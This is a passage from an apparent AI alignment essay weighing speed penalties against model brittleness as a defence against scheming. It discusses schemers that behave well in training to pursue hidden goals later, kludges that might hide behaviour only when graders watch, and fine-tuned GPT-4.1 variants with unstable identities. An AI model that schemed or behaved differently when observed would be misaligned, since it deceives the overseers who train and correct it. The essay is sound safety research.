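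People who want to cause harm can also look for the gaps. Defenders have to find a gap before attackers do, and the same attack works on every copy of the model. An attacker could therefore use a brittle model in charge of something important to do harm that serves the attacker's goal. This narrows the first difference between brittle models and schemers, which was that a brittle model's errors serve no goal.

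Brittleness may also be temporary, because developers who notice it are likely to give the model more computation. Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets improved performance and made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Developers could also add computation by averaging many attempts, which would let them keep a penalty on each attempt, but averaging fixes only errors that vary between attempts. Errors from stored rules need a better method, which may take more steps. If it does, developers would have to loosen the limit that was meant to keep schemers out.

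How much this helps a schemer depends on whether the model is retrained. The planning network with ten steps couldn't use extra time, so letting a brittle model run longer may do little. Retraining it under a weaker penalty restores the conditions in which the extra time needed for scheming was barely penalized.

Hubinger expects more speed bias to help safety at some risk to performance. If performance does suffer, he writes in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, it is very unclear whether developers should use their "alignment tax" (the performance they are willing to give up for safety) on speed. A developer who gives up 5% of a model's performance for a speed penalty can't give up the same 5% for closer monitoring or more testing.

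A speed penalty can reduce the risk of scheming less if scheming is already unlikely. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* estimates a chance of about 15% for the first AIs that could speed up alignment research tenfold, even with whatever countermeasures people use. Its author might have guessed about 25% in 2022. Suppose a speed penalty cut the chance from 15% to 10% but was certain to make the model more brittle. It would be worth using if the harm from a schemer were more than 20 times the added harm from brittleness. If it cut the chance by only one percentage point, the harm from a schemer would have to be more than 100 times the added harm.

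People who expect a schemer to take permanent control would accept either ratio, but those who expect it to be caught after some damage might accept neither, particularly if the brittle model would run hospitals or power grids.

### Many small drives and no single goal

A model might be more goal-directed than a table of rules and still have no overall goal. Carlsmith calls this "messy goal-directedness". The model's behaviour comes from a jumble of heuristics, local values and sub-goals that don't divide neatly into what it wants and how it gets it. A customer service model, for example, might tend to close cases quickly, avoid refunds and please whoever is writing to it, without any of these tendencies serving a larger plan. A model with clean goal-directedness, by contrast, has a final goal and a separate engine for achieving it, so someone could in principle replace the goal and leave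 the engine alone.

The behavioral selection model, a framework from 2025, allows for this possibility. It predicts an AI's motivations based on which ones lead to behaviour that training keeps, and so go on to influence the AI after release. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists the framework's three main families of motivation that are best at gaining this influence. Fitness-seekers want the influence itself, or something that leads closely to it, such as a high training score. Schemers want something that the influence would let them achieve later. Kludges are sets of motivations that are less directly tied to the influence but together happen to produce behaviour that training keeps.

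A speed penalty should favour kludges, because their drives lead to the behaviour directly. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour now serves its goal later, and a fitness-seeker has to work out what earns a high score. *Thinking about reasoning models* makes a similar argument without relying on speed. Current models can't easily guess how developers will grade them, so its author expects it to be more efficient for training to teach a character that tries hard in the right way than one that reasons about grading. A commenter disagreed, pointing to an OpenAI model that reasoned at great length about what its reward might be. The author replied that those examples came from environments that prompted the model towards such behaviour.

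Tests in training may not distinguish a kludge from the other two families. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that models that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results after release, depending on their motivations. A kludge is likely to fail where drives that always agreed in training start to conflict. The coin agent, for example, had learned to go to the place that had always held the coin, and it still went there competently after the coin was moved. This failure is more purposeful than a wrong sum, but it doesn't require the model to hide anything. A kludge would have a reason to hide something only if one of its drives was to look good to graders, and then only when a grader was around.

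A kludge can also lack a stable character. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 that misbehaved after being trained on a narrow set of examples, a method from earlier research. One version, trained to write insecure code, averaged about 2.4 positions per question. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Another, trained on harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who they themselves were as when they asked who the model was. A model this inconsistent would struggle to carry out a long plan, whether its own or its developers'.

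In the same study, researchers trained two other versions on politically slanted answers about economics, and mixing in an equal amount of ordinary examples restored their consistency. The trial was small, but it suggests that varied data could make a model more consistent as well as help it handle more kinds of input. Developers would want this in an honest model but would have reason to fear it in one with a bad goal.

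According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the framework doesn't account for how reflection changes an AI's motivations. Reflection could turn a kludge into a schemer, because a model with many conflicting drives might notice the conflict, decide which drive matters most and start planning around it. That takes long stretches of thought, which a speed penalty discourages. If developers later relax the penalty because the model is too brittle, they also give it more time to reflect.
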